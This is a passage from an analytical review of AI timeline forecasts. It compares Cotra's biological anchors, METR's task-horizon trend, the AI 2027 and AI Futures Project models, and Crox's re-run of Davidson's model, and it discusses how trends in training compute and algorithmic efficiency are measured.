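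The effective horizon of a model's training can be much shorter than the tasks the model can finish. To illustrate how companies train AI, AI Futures Project suggested that perhaps 90% of training is predicting the next token, 9% is simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% is everything else. Suppose a data point takes one second in the first group, one minute in the second and one hour in the third. The average is 0.9 + 5.4 + 36, or about 42 seconds, which is close to the 32-second median of Cotra's short-horizon class. If models trained on a mixture like this can finish tasks that take people hours, METR's results are evidence that training with short effective horizons can produce more capable models than Cotra feared.

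The two horizons may also increase together. METR suggested that the faster growth since 2024 might come from reinforcement learning in which developers reward an agent for the outcome of a whole task. The agent then has to work through the task before the developer learns anything from it, which lengthens the effective horizon. If longer tasks need much more of this training, an increase in METR's measure would imply an increase in Cotra's. Estimating the size of that increase would require data on how companies divide their training computation, which METR's tests do not provide.

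A training run with as much effective compute as the hypothesis requires would test it directly. Cotra's median estimate of that requirement was 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. After five years of algorithmic progress, that is equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms if efficiency improved 2.5x a year, and to 5 × 10³¹ if it improved 10x a year. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has run the test, and the answer depends on how fast algorithms improved, not on task lengths.

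Alexander adds that if serious self-improvement needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, all three of Cotra's horizon anchors were wrong by at least an order of magnitude. Even if the two kinds of horizon were the same, this would be true only of the anchors' medians, because a working month of 167 hours is about seven days of continuous time, which falls within Cotra's medium range of 17 minutes to almost 12 days.

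### How long a horizon is enough

To get a date from METR's series, a forecaster has to choose what horizon would be transformative. METR chose one month, for two reasons quoted by AI Futures Project. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month for a task could write large applications, found startups and make new scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long new employees take to learn the job and begin to produce value. AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2030 on the long-run trend and in 2027 on the faster recent trend.

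Both reasons are sensible, but neither is a measurement. METR has also suggested that a horizon of only tens of hours might be enough to automate much of AI research, according to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critique of this kind of extrapolation. At the other extreme, Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project gave a range of required horizons for superhuman coding that extended to 1,200 years, because he thought an AI might need a horizon that long on METR's tidy tasks to manage a few months of real work.

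The table shows how long it would take to reach each of these thresholds, and a one-year threshold, from a horizon of 16 hours. It counts a year as 2,000 working hours. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon required | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
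| 40 hours | 0.8 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 1 month | 2.0 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 1 year | 4.1 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,200 years | 10.0 years | 5.7 years | 2.8 years |

The last column illustrates superexponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks. With these numbers, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, so even an enormous error about the threshold would change the forecast date only slightly. AI Futures Project argues for this pattern on the grounds that people handle long projects by planning, keeping records and dividing the work into smaller goals. For an AI that has learned these skills, a ten-year project might be little harder than a one-year project. This is plausible, but the data do not yet establish it. METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better than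 a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

The threshold also depends on which tasks METR's number represents. METR (2026) reports that horizons for computer tasks that rely on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% horizon on one class of easily checked software tasks at a month or more by March 2026. AI may therefore already have reached METR's threshold on those tasks without transforming the economy. This is evidence that a month is too short a threshold for tasks that are so easy to check, but it doesn't show whether a month would be enough on messier work.

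Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, collected figures from inside AI companies that point to much shorter horizons on real work. Naam put the best model's 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours in September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own staff's tasks, which works out to about 12 minutes. The ratio is uncertain because Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capabilities, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it was using. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But a gap of 133 times is about seven doublings, so even if the ratio is several times too large, the two estimates would still be years apart at the slower growth rate.

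METR has responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. This makes forecasting harder, because the measurements are becoming least reliable just as models approach the proposed thresholds.

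### The forecasts behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project built on METR's series in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The scenario's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

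The forecast's first method extends METR's trend until it reaches the necessary horizon. METR used a single threshold for that horizon, while AI Futures Project asked forecasters for a probability distribution. One expert estimated about six weeks, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours (two working years). The two ends differ by a factor of 250, or about eight doublings. The trend would therefore reach the upper end 2.7 years after the lower end if the horizon doubles every four months, and 4.6 years after it if the horizon doubles every seven months.

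The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI scores would level off near the maximum, and then how long it would take to close each gap between doing well on RE-Bench and replacing an engineer. The list of gaps plays the same role as the threshold. Critics often object that people are poor at listing what a job requires and discover more gaps after AI has closed the first ones. The forecasters conceded that the maximum score they had used was a guess.

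Trends in computation had little effect on these dates. *AI 2027* came with a separate forecast of computing power, and the timelines model assumed that growth in compute and algorithms would slow to about half its earlier rate after 2028. That slowdown affects only the scenarios in which superhuman coders arrive later than that. The median date was December 2028 for Lifland and October 2027 for Nikola Jurkovic of METR. Three members of the forecasting company FutureSearch averaged January 2032. All of them had METR's data, so the four-year spread came mostly from differing judgements about what the data meant.

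Forecasters could check the scenario's pace afterwards. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Forecasters had no similar way to grade the required horizon, because nobody had yet built a superhuman coder.

### Effective compute returns

The successor to those forecasts, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), made effective compute central again. It simulates growth in training compute and software efficiency, including the speed-up from AI doing part of the research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than *AI 2027* had.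 Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

No dataset gives the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, so AI Futures Project estimated it from task length. The forecasters fitted METR's time horizon against effective compute, chose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and calculated how much effective compute would produce it. Cotra had instead estimated the required FLOP by starting from the brain.

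In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters used METR's data to update the doubling time, and one of them also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one based on judgement. At a constant four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The shape of the curve matters even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of the model's 33 parameters, which determines whether the horizon grows superexponentially, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Years of METR data had not removed this 21-year uncertainty, which is similar in scale to Cotra's uncertainty about horizon length. The note offers an alternative model with eight parameters and no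 such dependence on the time horizon.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the threshold and gave the most weight to one, coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no help. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

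The uplift threshold matters less than a required horizon does, since raising the uplift needed for the Automated Coder from 20 to 32 moves the date by less than four months. But present uplift is hard to establish. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4. Starting from 1.2 makes the forecast date about a year later, and starting from 4 makes it eight months earlier. The change of method replaced uncertainty about the required horizon with uncertainty about present uplift, which is probably an improvement because researchers can run better studies of engineers working today.

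For the other new method, the forecasters fitted the leading developer's revenue to AI capability and guessed how much a company would be earning when it achieved the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that task horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. The agreement is modest evidence because one person chose the inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

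The revision also switched the model's main display to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 126, and Lifland and colleagues put the frontier in August 2026 at 161, rising by 15 points a year. They assume that each additional OOM of effective compute adds the same number of points. They switched to the ECI partly because they had come to doubt that a single quantity of training compute determines capability. The model's input series, which one of them called "somewhat rough", had not been updated since December.

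Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the newest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR studied how far AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They then discarded simulated futures that did not match the new estimate, and in the rest the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. A company reaches this milestone when it would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and all the forecasters now expected the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

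The observed speed-up of 1.7 narrowed the forecast, even though no one had measured the requirement directly, because that speed-up is more likely in simulations where the milestone is near. Outsiders have to take much of this observation on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### An unknown with new names

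All of these forecasts still relied on an unmeasured threshold. Later work replaced Cotra's compute requirement with a ratio between partial and full automation, a task length, a multiple of an engineer's speed, or a level of revenue. Davidson now uses different units too. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) describes a loop in which more ECI points yield more research labour, which yields more research and then more ECI points. He still considers it an open question whether that loop would keep accelerating once AI does all the research.

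Changing the unit did have practical value. Forecasters can measure today's models in task length or uplift, so they can see how far AI has come on the same scale as their threshold. They can also test these thresholds along the way, which the anchors almost never allowed. If models reach a horizon of 40 hours on a reliable test and companies still need their engineers, forecasters can discard 40 hours as a threshold for the Automated Coder and test the next candidate after the horizon doubles once or twice more.

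Some of the apparent gain in precision comes from choosing a nearer milestone. An interval from 16 to 4,000 hours corresponds to less than five years, while Cotra's distribution covers decades, but the interval is for automated coding and Cotra's distribution is for a transformation of the economy. A forecaster who starts with automated coding still has to estimate how much further AI must improve, how quickly AI research would speed up, and how soon the rest of the economy would follow.

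The usual summary, that later forecasters kept the trend data and dropped the anchors, is only partly right, because the trends changed as well. Davidson kept an anchor and a low rate of algorithmic progress. METR's extrapolation used no compute trends, and *AI 2027* used them only lightly. The *AI Futures Model* fits the summary best, since it uses effective compute as its main quantity and sets the required amount in new ways.

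| Forecast | Trends used | Threshold | Basis of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Hardware, spending and algorithms, with feedback from automation | 10³⁶ FLOP for full automation, 10³² for 20% | Biological anchors and a best guess of the gap |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Compute and algorithms; the model calculates investment | Effective compute needed to automate tasks | Assumptions that users can change |
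| METR's extrapolation, 2025 | METR's task time horizon | One month | Arguments about what a month of work includes |
| AI 2027, 2025 | METR's task time horizon and RE-Bench; compute mainly as a later slowdown | Horizon for a superhuman coder, or a list of remaining gaps | Forecasters' judgement |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Effective compute and METR's task time horizon | Effective compute at a chosen horizon | Judgement about the horizon |
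| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Effective compute, ECI, task time horizon, uplift and revenue | Automated Coder, for example at an uplift of 20 | Judgement, with surveys and studies of present uplift |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The same model, filtered by METR's estimate of acceleration | Superhuman AI Researcher | Comparison with human researchers, plus the model's assumptions |

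## 2025 and 2026: the models are run again with measured trends

In 2025 John Crox re-ran Davidson's model with two changes. Crox replaced the model's growth rates with rates that Epoch AI had measured, and cut the computation required for full automation with 2022 algorithms from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox reported the date under each change alone and under both together, so readers can separate their effects.

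| Computation required | Growth of 2.5x a year | Growth of about 12x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | About 2040 | Late 2034 |
| 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by about five years, and the lower requirement alone by eight. Together they bring it forward by 11 years, less than the sum, because each change leaves a shorter wait for the other to reduce. Crox credited the measured trends with about half of the total. That is reasonable if the trends are corrected first, but if the requirement is lowered first, the trends add only about three years. Averaging the results from the two orders gives four years for the trends and seven for the requirement.

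Those shares depend on how Davidson's model works. Dividing the gap between GPT-4 (about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022) and the training requirement by the growth rate gives 2048 with the original settings and 2028 with both changes. By the same averaging, the trends account for about 14 of those 20 years and the requirement for six. Davidson's model is less sensitive to the trends partly because it assumes that AI speeds up research and attracts investment as it improves, which brings the slow-growth date forward from 2048 to 2040. The model also caps the share of computing hardware that developers can use for training at 10%, which probably explains why fast growth gives late 2034 in the model but 2032 by simple division.

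### A requirement worked out from below

Crox started with the models of 2024 and worked up, whereas Davidson had started with 10³⁶ FLOP, a figure taken from the biological anchors, and worked down to partial automation.

Crox first estimated the effective compute of those models. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by a standard formula (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens). Crox raised this to 5 × 10²⁶ to account for algorithms improving about 3x a year since 2022. OpenAI had not published the size of its o1 model, so Crox inferred it from the price OpenAI charged developers and estimated the model's effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP.

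Crox then guessed that such models could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, weighted by their economic value. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 20% automation takes two orders of magnitude (OOM) more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. If each doubling of the automated share takes the same number of OOM, a model at 2.5% has covered about 0.6 OOM of the first two. Raising 10²⁷ FLOP by the remaining 5.4 OOM gives about 2.5 × 10³² FLOP, close to the figure Crox used.

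The 2.5% was a guess based on some evidence. On METR's RE-Bench tasks, the best models of late 2024 scored about as well as researchers given roughly four hours, at about a tenth of the cost. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI expected software engineering to drive most of the early automation. No formula turns either finding into a percentage, and Crox admitted the 2.5% was hard to ground empirically. As a rough check, 1% of a $500,000 salary is about $400 a month, and Crox thought researchers would probably pay more than that for AI tools.

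Raising this guess from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by only about 1.5 OOM, or less than a year and a half at 12x growth. Using Davidson's gap is the weaker step. His original curve put 1% automation at 10³⁰ FLOP, about a thousand times the effective compute of the best models in 2024. If those models could already do 2.5% of AI research, part of the curve was wrong. Crox shifted the whole curve down by almost 4 OOM, which left the gap unchanged. Another forecaster could accept the same observation, leave full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP, and conclude that the gap is much wider than Davidson thought.

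Crox's conservative scenario partly reflects that reading. It assumes 1% automation in 2024 and a gap of 8 orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement at 10³⁵ FLOP. Current model capabilities are therefore evidence about the requirement, of a kind the anchors almost entirely lacked, but this evidence is mainly about the easiest tasks.

In the central scenario Crox also slowed the growth of compute and algorithms, because training runs would otherwise become too expensive around 2030. The conservative scenario slowed this growth more sharply, and the aggressive one kept the current rates. The central scenario put full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026 and the conservative one in 2035, with an average of 2030. By December 2026 the aggressive scenario was almost certain to miss its date. In the central scenario, AI would automate at least 20% of AI research by the end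 of 2026 but barely change the pace of progress. That effect looks too small, since Lifland and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

### How fast Cotra expected compute to grow

In February 2026, Scott Alexander used Crox's comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to explain why Cotra's dates had been too late. He wrote that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, and that leaving out the lengthening of training runs was a reasonable simplification. Their serious mistake, he wrote, was expecting algorithms to improve about 1.3x a year, when they improved about 3x.

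Alexander puts the forecast growth in effective compute at 3.6x a year and the actual growth at 10.7x. Crox's figures are 2.5x and about 12x. The measured rates are close because both multiply growth in physical compute by 3x for algorithms, with Alexander using 3.6x for physical compute and Crox using 4x. The gap between the forecast rates is proportionally larger, and Cotra's inputs suggest a possible reason for it.

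Her inputs from 2025 onward, as Hadshar summarises them, imply growth of 2.1x to 2.5x a year, or up to 2.6x while spending doubles every two years. This is consistent with the 2.5x that Crox gives for Davidson's model.

Cotra expected faster growth before 2025, with the cost of a training run rising from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, or about 2.2x a year. With the same hardware and algorithm rates, effective compute then grows 3.5x to 4.1x a year. Alexander's forecast rate of 3.6x is therefore defensible for the early 2020s, but he doesn't limit it to those years. It also equals his figure for the measured growth of physical compute, so he may have copied the wrong number. For the 2030s and later, 2.5x better summarizes what Cotra assumed.

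The choice affects how much of the shortfall is due to the algorithm forecast. Measured in orders of magnitude, and using Alexander's 1.3x for expected algorithmic progress, that share is about 77% if the overall forecast was 3.6x and about 58% if it was 2.5x. In the second case, the rest comes from physical compute, which grew about twice as fast as Cotra's inputs imply for the years after 2025. Her forecast of a $1 billion training run was good, but she expected spending to grow much more slowly after that, and so far it has not.

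Alexander traces the error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress to the easy target in Hernandez and Brown's study, which found an improvement of 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed slower progress than the study found, which explains about a third of the gap between her 1.3x and the later figure of 3x. The study's low rate explains the rest.

### The ceiling on better algorithms

Alexander also argues that correcting only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to present views. He overlooks a limit in her model, which allowed better algorithms to reduce the requirement for the medium-horizon hypothesis by only about 3 OOM by 2100. At 3x a year, progress would reach that limit in just over six years, by 2026.

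A simplified version of Cotra's model, in which every trend continues without slowing until it reaches its ceiling, shows how much this matters. The largest run in 2025 uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Cotra projected, and after that spending and hardware prices together add 0.24 OOM a year. Once algorithms have improved by the full 3 OOM, the medium-horizon median falls from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which developers can afford in about 2045. The date is the same at Cotra's slower rate of algorithmic progress, because algorithms still reach their ceiling before then, in 2040. If algorithms improve 3x a year with no ceiling, the date is about 2033.

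Cotra's actual curves level off gradually, so a faster rate would have helped somewhat. But most of the benefit would have required raising the ceiling too, which was another judgement based on little data. The ceiling may also explain why Hadshar saw so little change after slowing algorithmic progress in the tournament version of the model.

This makes it harder to credit the critics who came close to finding the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that Cotra's model added little to the assumption that hardware would keep improving, and had mentioned almost in passing that the algorithm forecast had very little support. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rejects the main argument but praises the passing remark for identifying the number that mattered. Alexander also thinks a formal sensitivity analysis, with distributions in place of point estimates, might have exposed the problem.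 But an analysis that varied the rate and kept the ceiling fixed could easily have missed it.

Crox's result does not show that measured trends were enough either. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox got late 2034 with those numbers alone. The 2030 figure also depends on the much lower requirement, which came from the guess about 2.5% of research tasks.

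### Eighteen years or seven

Alexander's other main conclusion is that the choice of anchor mattered little. Cotra's medians for the short and long horizons, 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, are seven orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute takes 17.6 years to grow by that much if it grows 2.5x a year, and 6.8 years if it grows 10.7x a year. The table starts from GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and leaves out ceilings and any feedback from AI doing research.

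| Horizon class | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Date at 2.5x a year | Date at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10³¹ | 2039 | 2027 |
| Medium | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2048 | 2031 |
| Long | 10³⁸ | 2057 | 2034 |

Even the long-horizon date at the measured growth rate comes five years before the short-horizon date at Cotra's assumed rate. A forecaster who knew the growth rate but not the horizon would have done better than one who knew the horizon but used Cotra's growth rate. This is the best support for Alexander's view, and it holds even if the anchors are poor. When growth is faster, the same uncertainty about the requirement spreads the forecast dates over fewer years.

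Fast growth in effective compute narrows the spread between the dates only while it continues. If effective compute grows 10.7x a year until 2030 and 2.5x a year after that, because companies run out of money, power or chips, the short-horizon date is still 2027, but the long-horizon date moves from 2034 to about 2041. The spread almost doubles, to 13 years, and a forecaster again needs to know whether the requirement is high or low. Crox expected energy and cost to start limiting training runs around 2030.

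### Whether the anchors deserve credit

Alexander notes that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours or days, is near the middle, and keeping only that one barely changes the median. He is unsure whether this means the method worked or Cotra was lucky.

One reader argued in a published rebuttal that the cancelling was a bad sign. The reader compared it to an economist who predicts normal growth on average, but whose low estimate assumes the Second Coming and whose high estimate assumes that aliens will share their technology. The extremes would balance, but they would also be a reason to distrust the estimates in between, since the same person produced them all. The reader considered Cotra's evolution anchor, with its vast population of worms, to be one of these extremes.

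The rebuttal also explains when combining rough estimates gives a reliable result. If five guesses are each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, their errors partly cancel, and their product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. The product is unreliable if one guess could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Averaging several methods helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but not when all of them rest on a mistaken idea of what determines the answer.

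That is a good objection to treating the middle of Cotra's distribution as a finding. Horizon length alone ranged over nine OOM, far too wide a range for guesses to average out. The comparison with the economist is less fair, because Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% weight and used it as a high estimate for a reason, which is that evolution did produce intelligence. The table above also does not depend on the anchors cancelling out, because at fast growth the forecast would have fallen between 2027 and 2034 with any of the three horizons.

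The rebuttal next argues that a new method had changed the relation between training compute and ability, much as Yudkowsky had warned. From 2024, developers got large improvements by using more test-time compute, which means letting models reason for longer before answering. GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* acknowledges a bend in METR's time horizons around 2024 but considers it too small to be the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky meant. Another reader agreed, arguing that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress almost free, but that for long enough tasks it soon costs more than hiring a person.

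Part of this disagreement is about how to classify new methods. If a model that reasons for longer matches one with ten times the training compute, a forecaster can record the improvement as a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Almost any new method can be fitted into the framework this way, so the fit is a weak test of whether Yudkowsky was right. A new method can still break the assumption that efficiency improves at a steady rate, which Cotra used to turn FLOP into dates.

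The rebuttal's final objection is that estimating the requirement was the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it badly wrong. Others had kept the rest of her framework and replaced that estimate. The claim about difficulty is persuasive, since better trend data became available within a few years and no comparable data on the requirement did. The claim that she got it badly wrong goes beyond the evidence. Her date now looks too late, but that could be because she estimated too high a requirement, projected growth that was too slow, or both.

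### Yudkowsky returns to the argument

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (December 2025) cited Cotra's median of about 30 years as an example of what he saw as Open Philanthropy's bad judgement about AI. He believed such estimates had guided its grants and crowded out better views, and he asked people who knew the organisation to correct him if he was wrong.

Several people objected in replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One said that many staff at Open Philanthropy had expected AI sooner than Cotra's median, and that most of the money for AI safety went to work aimed at scenarios with earlier dates or higher risk. Another said that Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run was far more accurate than the superforecasters' $35 million, and concluded that the wider world had underestimated AI much more than she had. The commenters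 defended her spending forecast but said little about the anchors.

A third commenter doubted that Yudkowsky's own dates had held up better. In 2017 he had bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving then might have a fair chance of seeing their child reach kindergarten, which the commenter read as a median of about 2028. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying many wrong things. He said he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, but that if she insisted on a direction, her dates were too late. By current expectations he was right about the direction, though that is much easier to get right than a date.

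People forecasting without a model had also produced earlier dates. In a second discussion of the post, a participant reported a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Eight people, most of them staff, each drew a probability curve for when they expected human-level AI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, three at 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle one, 2034, is closer to present expectations than Cotra's 2050, though her model was far more detailed. This is weak evidence that intuition works better, because there were only eight guesses, they spread over 55 years, and the earliest date passed without human-level AI.

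In the sharpest exchange, with Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo recalled that he had replaced each number in Cotra's spreadsheet with one he believed and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in. He thought this suggested that people start with an intuition and then look for inputs that support it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that they still played a central part.

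Both points still hold in light of the later evidence. Cotra's framework did let people find and correct specific errors, as Crox did with the trends. But Kokotajlo reached about 2030 largely by lowering the requirement, Crox reached it with faster trends and a lower requirement, and the medium-horizon anchor gives 2031 with measured growth and no change to the requirement. Since different corrections lead to nearly the same date, agreement on the date is not enough to determine which of them was right.

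So far, training runs have tested only the bottom of Cotra's distribution. If algorithms improved 3x a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is above the lifetime median of 10²⁸ FLOP but 2 OOM below the short-horizon median. Nobody can check the rest of the distribution until a transformative model exists, and even then the check will be rough, because the model's training compute has to be converted to 2020 algorithms. For a model trained in 2030, the conversion would multiply compute by about 60,000 if algorithms improved 3x a year and by ten billion if they improved 10x a year. That 5 OOM difference is enough to change whether the result supports a short horizon or a medium one.

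## 2025 and 2026: how well the trends themselves can be measured

Forecasters need a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency to convert a modern training run to 2020 algorithms, but researchers observe this trend less directly than the others. Chip prices are the easiest to observe, because manufacturers publish how many operations a chip performs per second and sellers quote a price. Spending and training compute are harder, because outsiders usually have to reconstruct them from partial information about a model. To estimate algorithmic efficiency, researchers compare a real training run with one that developers hardly ever carry out, using old methods and enough extra computation to match the new result.

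### Chip prices and training compute

Even the measured trend in chip prices depends on what one counts. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that FLOP per dollar grows 30% a year, while Epoch AI's dashboard gives 49% a year since 2023. Over ten years, the two rates would lead to values of FLOP per dollar about 0.6 OOM apart.

The number of operations a chip can do per second also depends on the length of the numbers it works with. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of the size of AI models, noted that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The ratio for older chips was usually two. A developer that switches to shorter numbers gets more FLOP for the same money, though each operation is less precise.

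The dataset on training compute is much larger than it was in 2022, when Sevilla and colleagues worked from 123 systems. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a public database of more than 3,700 models. But the leading companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train their newest models, and those models determine where the trend is now.

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN. Outside estimates had been far higher, Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

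Nesov's response shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Nesov had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) and 120 training tokens for each. That estimate was based partly on Anthropic's prices, with assumptions about its profit margin and how fully it uses its chips. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed 450 billion and 60. By the standard formula of six FLOP per parameter per token, the first pair gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the second gives 7 × 10²⁵. Two modest revisions together cut the compute estimate by a factor of four.

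An error of that size would matter little in a trend covering ten orders of magnitude if it affected every model equally, but it matters more if it affects only recent ones. Suppose training compute seemed to grow 5x a year for three years, but the last estimate was four times the true value. Compute then actually grew about 3.15x a year. Efficiency must also have grown faster than it seemed, because the last model reached the same capability with a quarter of the estimated compute. An estimate of 3x a year for efficiency growth would rise to about 4.8x. Effective compute, the product of the two, would still grow 15x a year, but the forecast would change if spending is likely to level off before algorithms stop improving.

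The disclosure covers "most" models, and Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It therefore shows that outsiders overestimated the training compute of many models, but not that the largest training runs have stopped growing.

Companies have a reason to withhold such figures. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that publishing them put the company at a competitive disadvantage. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's study of its research, it said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competitors would most like to have the figures that would best show how fast efficiency is improving. Still, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*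 that developers regularly report how they divide their computation, and it gave a snapshot of its own figures.

### Two ways to estimate efficiency

In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho collected the published estimates of efficiency growth for language models. Including their margins of error, the estimates range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Ho's own best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though Ho jokingly acknowledged that the guess might be somewhat arbitrary.

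One way to estimate the rate is to fix a level of capability, find models that reach it with less and less training compute, and fit a line to compute against release date. The slope gives the rate. Few models have both the right level of capability and a known amount of training compute, so a line may be fitted to only a handful of points. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is fivefold progress in a month, or about 240-million-fold (5¹²) in a year. Ho treats such results as obvious outliers and looks at the median of many lines.

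Measurements at a fixed capability also tend to show how quickly developers catch up with an existing model. A reader of *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objected that its result came mainly from including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both developers were widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and almost any later model looks efficient compared with these two.

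Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, has a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the training compute, not counting the teacher's own training. A compute-based forecast concerns the first model to reach a new level of capability. That model has no better teacher to learn from, so the catch-up rate is probably too fast to use in such a forecast.

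The other way is to fit an equation to many models at once, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image classifiers. A simple version is:

capability = *a* × log₁₀(training compute) + *b* × years + constant

Here *a* is the increase in a capability score from one OOM of compute, and *b* is the increase from a year of progress at fixed compute. A year of progress therefore raises the score as much as *b* ÷ *a* OOM of compute.

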